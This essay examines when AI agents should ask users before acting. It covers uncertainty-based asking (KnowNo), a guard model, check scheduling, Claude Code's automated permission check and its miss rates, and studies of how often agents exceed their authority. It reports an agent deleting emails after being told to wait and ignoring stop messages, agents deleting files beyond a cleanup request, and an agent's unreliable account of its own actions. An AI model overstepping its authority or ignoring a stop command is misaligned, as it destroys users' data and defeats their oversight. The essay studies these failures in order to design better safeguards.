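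In practice, the agent doesn't know *p*. If it has overlooked the photographs, it may put the risk at 0.01% and delete the folder. When it knows that its estimate is rough, it should compare the two possible mistakes. Suppose the risk could be anywhere from 0.05% to 2%, and the owner is reliable. Asking is worse than deleting by 0.5 if the risk is really 0.05%, but better by 19 if it is 2%. The agent should therefore ask unless it has good evidence that the risk is at the low end.

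### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each question separately, but a question can make the owner less careful with later ones. Suppose one question lowers *r* by 0.001 for each of the next 100 questions. If those questions are about similar folders, the total loss is 100 × 0.001 × 20 = 2, which is twice what the rule subtracts for the owner's attention. Including this loss reduces the value of asking a perfect owner from 3.9 to 1.9. An agent that ignores this effect will ask too often.

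The rule also assumes that holding back does no harm. If a backup is due that night and the disk is full, leaving the folder alone might have an expected loss of 5. Asking is then better than holding back if the owner stops more than about 56% of harmful actions, rather than 80%. If holding back had an expected loss of more than 15.1 and nobody could reach the owner, deleting the folder would be better than leaving it alone.

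When an action could be catastrophic, the rule favors asking only if the owner almost never lets a harmful action through. If *L* is a million, the owner must stop more than 99.98% of harmful actions for asking to be better than holding back. Nobody is that reliable, so the agent should hold back or find an alternative whose harm could be repaired.

Finally, the rule does not account for responsibility. The photographs are worth the same whether or not the owner clicked yes, but the click changes whom people blame. A company can point to the owner's approval even if it knew the owner was unlikely to read the request, so the request may do more to protect the company than the photographs.

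An agent can also do wrong without causing any loss. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) imagine a user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent deletes some on its own, and they turn out to be promotions. Under the rule, this would count as a success, even though Emily had kept the decision for herself. Designers could add a penalty for acting without permission, though it is hard to say how large it should be.

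### Asking when several actions look plausible

No widely used system applies the whole rule. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, concentrate on the robot's uncertainty. Their method, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, then proposes four possible next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth option, which is that the right step isn't listed.
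2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. KnowNo discards every option whose probability is below a threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers. Ren and colleagues collected 400 examples and looked at the probability the model gave to the right option in each. To keep the right option about 85% of the time, KnowNo sets the threshold so that about 85% of those probabilities reach it. Suppose this gives a threshold of 0.3. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks which bowl they mean.

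The method works even if the model's probabilities are poor, because the robot asks more questions when the model is worse. In a set of kitchen tasks, the robot asked for help 67% of the time with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last options on the list.

In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to someone's preferences. KnowNo achieved a 74% success rate against a target of 75%, compared with 38% for a robot that never asked. KnowNo needed help on 58% of steps, while a simpler method with similar success needed it on 72%. However, KnowNo asked at least one question in 92% of trials.

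The guarantee requires the person to answer correctly (an *r* of 1) and new situations to resemble the 400 examples. A more serious problem for dangerous actions is that KnowNo treats all mistakes alike. Suppose the model on the laptop gives "delete the folder" a probability of 95% and "keep the photographs" 5%. With a threshold of 0.3, KnowNo would delete the folder without asking, although a 5% risk is 50 times the level at which asking a reliable owner becomes worthwhile. A threshold low enough to protect the photographs would also produce many more questions about harmless choices.

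### Executing, asking or refusing

*SAFETY SENTRY* describes a small guard model that reviews each action before the agent carries it out and decides whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. The guard's input includes the task, the agent's earlier actions and sometimes a note about the user's attitude to risk.

The guard gives each decision a probability. If "refuse" has the highest, it refuses. Otherwise, it calculates

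*q* = *P*(execute) / (*P*(execute) + *P*(ask))

and executes the action if *q* is at least as high as a threshold. For example, if the probabilities are 0.6 for executing, 0.3 for asking and 0.1 for refusing, *q* is 0.67. The guard executes the action with a threshold of 0.5 but asks with a threshold of 0.68. Changing the threshold never turns a refusal into permission.

Chen, Hu and Wang trained their guard on actions from working copies of office systems and from public benchmarks. Two language models labelled the actions, and the researchers settled disagreements. On 1,436 test actions, the guard made the right decision 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the other models. It asked before executing 5% of the actions it should have executed without asking, and it executed 5% of those it should have asked about.

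The guard had an advantage in this comparison because the other models were not trained on these labels. On an email system it had not seen in training, its accuracy dropped to 85%, compared with 81% for Opus 4.7. It also asked a needless question for 16.5% of the actions it should have executed.

The guard also learned to follow individual users' preferences. One test added notes about the user that changed the correct decision, for example that the user was cautious and wanted to confirm anything irreversible. The guard was right 87% of the time with these notes, almost the same as without them, while Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 56.5%.

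The rule's main weakness is that people must set the threshold by hand. The best balance between the two kinds of error required a threshold of 0.78 for a password manager but only 0.38 for a system that handles support tickets. A higher threshold makes sense for the password manager, since a leaked password usually does more damage than a misfiled ticket. But *q* measures how likely the labellers would have been to choose "execute" over "ask", not the chance of harm. It also doesn't include the size of the loss or the reliability of the person who answers, so a designer can't calculate the right threshold from the rule.

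### Choosing when to check

An agent working through a long task also has to decide when to ask. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents. The participants commonly looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake. They corrected it, and the agent redid every step after it.

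Their model schedules checks to minimise the total time this takes. Its inputs are the chance that each step is right and the time required to check, diagnose and redo a step. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the best next check from each point. In one example with five steps, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two right and an 85% to 90% chance for each of the last three. After the user has confirmed the first step, the model schedules checks after the second, third and fifth, so the agent, which is more reliable by then, takes the last two steps without a check in between.

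In an experiment with 48 people and simulated agents, tasks took an average of 229 seconds with this schedule, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. Most participants (81%) preferred the schedule. It cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

People also spent 38% less time on each check, because they had fewer steps to review. This suggests that a few well-placed questions can be easier to answer than one big question at the end. But six of every seven tasks contained a mistake, so participants had good reason to check carefully. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether people stay alert when nearly every check finds nothing wrong.

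The model also assumes that people notice every mistake when they check, although participants in the earlier observations failed to identify the error in five of 40 trials. It measures losses only in time, and deleting a photograph takes an agent no longer than deleting a temporary file, even though redoing the task won't bring the photograph back. Zhou's team suggest including other kinds of loss and requiring a check before any high-stakes action, however reliable the agent is.

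### How Claude Code's automated check works

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with a check by a second model. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in this mode on every plan, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

Some actions skip the check. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder freely, since developers can usually review and undo such edits. Other actions, such as most shell commands, go through two stages. A quick filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model looks at the same information again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic's tests show what the second stage adds and what it loses:

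| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real cases of overreach missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the needless blocks but more than doubles the misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

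The checking model sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. So it also wouldn't see a list of the photographs in the backup folder. To protect the photographs, it would have to block the deletion on the grounds that a request to tidy the disk doesn't clearly cover that folder, and its instructions do encourage this kind of strictness.

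When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and goes back to asking the person. If no one is there to ask, it ends the run. Claude Code denies an action when the check fails to return a verdict. Users can add rules that always require their approval for an action or always forbid it.

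Handing control back to the person after three blocked actions gives only limited protection against an agent that keeps trying. If the check misses 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt is independent, the chance of blocking three in a row is 0.83³, or 57%. In the other 43% of cases, a dangerous action would get through before the person regained control. Repeated attempts are probably similar, though, so a check that blocks the first is likely to block the next two as well.

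The check replaces the teacher in the rule, with an *r* of 0.83, and takes almost no attention. Using it on the backup folder is then worth about 1.5, more than holding back or asking an inattentive owner. But this assumes that the check would catch the loss of the photographs as often as it caught the cases in Anthropic's test.

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), an outside test of the permission checks in three programming agents, gives reason to doubt them. Claude Code's check missed 67% of 24 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and blocked 42% of authorised ones. Codex's check missed 92% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. When the researchers added an explicit statement of what the user had authorised, Claude Code's misses fell to 8% and its needless blocks to 2%. The other two also improved greatly.

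Using the check on the backup folder would be worth −10.6 with the original error rates and 3.2 with the statement. The sample of 24 is small, but the size of the improvement suggests that these checks mainly lack information about what the user wants. One question at the start of a task, such as "Which folders may I delete from?", could therefore make many later checks more accurate.

A stronger model was less helpful. When the researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 for the second stage of Claude Code's check, the check missed only one of the 24 actions. But the model had refused all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. In a separate set of 224 authorised actions, needless blocks rose from 23 to 134.

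### Agents that act without asking

An instruction to ask first can fail even when it is clear. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails it would archive or delete. In posts quoted by Willison (2026), Yue recalled adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its conversation history to make room, and Yue said it lost the instruction in the process.

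The agent began deleting emails. Yue sent several messages from a phone, including "Stop don't do anything", but the agent carried on until Yue ran to the computer and shut it down. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. This seems to contradict Yue's explanation, but language models often give unreliable accounts of their own behaviour, and the agent may just have been agreeing with the accusation. The only safeguard was an instruction in the agent's own memory. A separate program that blocked deletions until Yue approved them would have worked whether or not the agent remembered the instruction.

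SmarterArticles also describes an experiment by Yubin Qu and colleagues that closely resembles the backup-files example. Claude Code, running an older model, deleted the only copy of a file of passwords and keys after a harmless request to clean up some files. Anthropic has recorded similar incidents among its own staff. In one, someone asked an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent tried to cancel the job with the most similar name, although it could have belonged to someone else.

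These are individual cases, but Zhang and colleagues measured in a controlled setting how often agents overstep. They turned 44 real cases into 286 tasks, each of which can be finished without exceeding the user's instructions. In one, the agent is allowed to read a forum to diagnose an error but not to post there. Four models attempted every task in each of three agent programs and at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs.

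The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and set-up. Overall, the rate barely changed with more reasoning, or with whether the forbidden action would cause direct harm. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with hidden malicious instructions and 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressures in matched tasks, so defences against attackers won't solve most of the problem.

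The tasks reproduce situations that had already led agents toward forbidden actions, so the 19.2% is not an estimate of the rate in everyday use. It could also be too low for these tasks, because the researchers counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance.

Agents could ask a simulated user for guidance at any time, but did so before finishing the task in only 32% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the type of task. Asking may still not be the reason for it, since a more cautious agent may both ask more and overstep less.

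The 14.0% is still high, especially because the simulated user refused every forbidden action that an agent proposed. An agent can ask a sensible question about one part of a task and then overstep in another. The agent on the laptop might ask which format the owner prefers for a list of old files, then delete the folder without mentioning the deletion.

### Keeping human approval or replacing most of it

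Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay involved in these decisions. They give five reasons:

1. An automated check compares an action with the user's request, but requests are often vague.
2. Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, so even a perfect model couldn't supply it.
3. An attacker who can fool the agent may be able to fool the model that checks it.
4. A rule such as "only read files in this folder" is more reliable than a model's guess about what the user would allow.
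5. None of the 21 products they examined relied on a model alone to judge whether actions were safe.

The last reason is much weaker now that Claude Code has made auto mode its default. The third is still a concern, although hiding files and web pages from the checking model should help. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with the check switched off, the attacks succeeded against its latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test is weak evidence of how much the check helps.

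The second reason is the most persuasive. No model can work out from the laptop whether the owner has copies of the photographs on a drive in a cupboard. The independent test of the three programming agents supports this reason, because the agents' checks improved so much when they had a clear statement of what the user had authorised.

The argument for replacing most human approvals with an automated check is that people don't review requests as carefully as approval requires. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. Fatigue doesn't affect it, and because it rarely interrupts people, they have less reason to switch it off. Even a mediocre check is better than a reviewer who approves nearly everything. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, where a large possible loss can justify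 the time spent reading carefully.

Both sides are partly right because they have different questions in mind. To answer "May I run this command?", the owner has to spot a technical danger, which a model can often do better. Only the owner knows the answer to "Do you have these photographs on another drive?" It makes sense to replace the first kind of question with an automated check, but the AI should still ask the second kind.

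Auto mode may discourage both. According to Anthropic's documentation, it nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's request explicitly relies on them. This is convenient for routine programming, where a wrong guess usually means a little rework. In the laptop example, it could prevent the question that would have saved the photographs.
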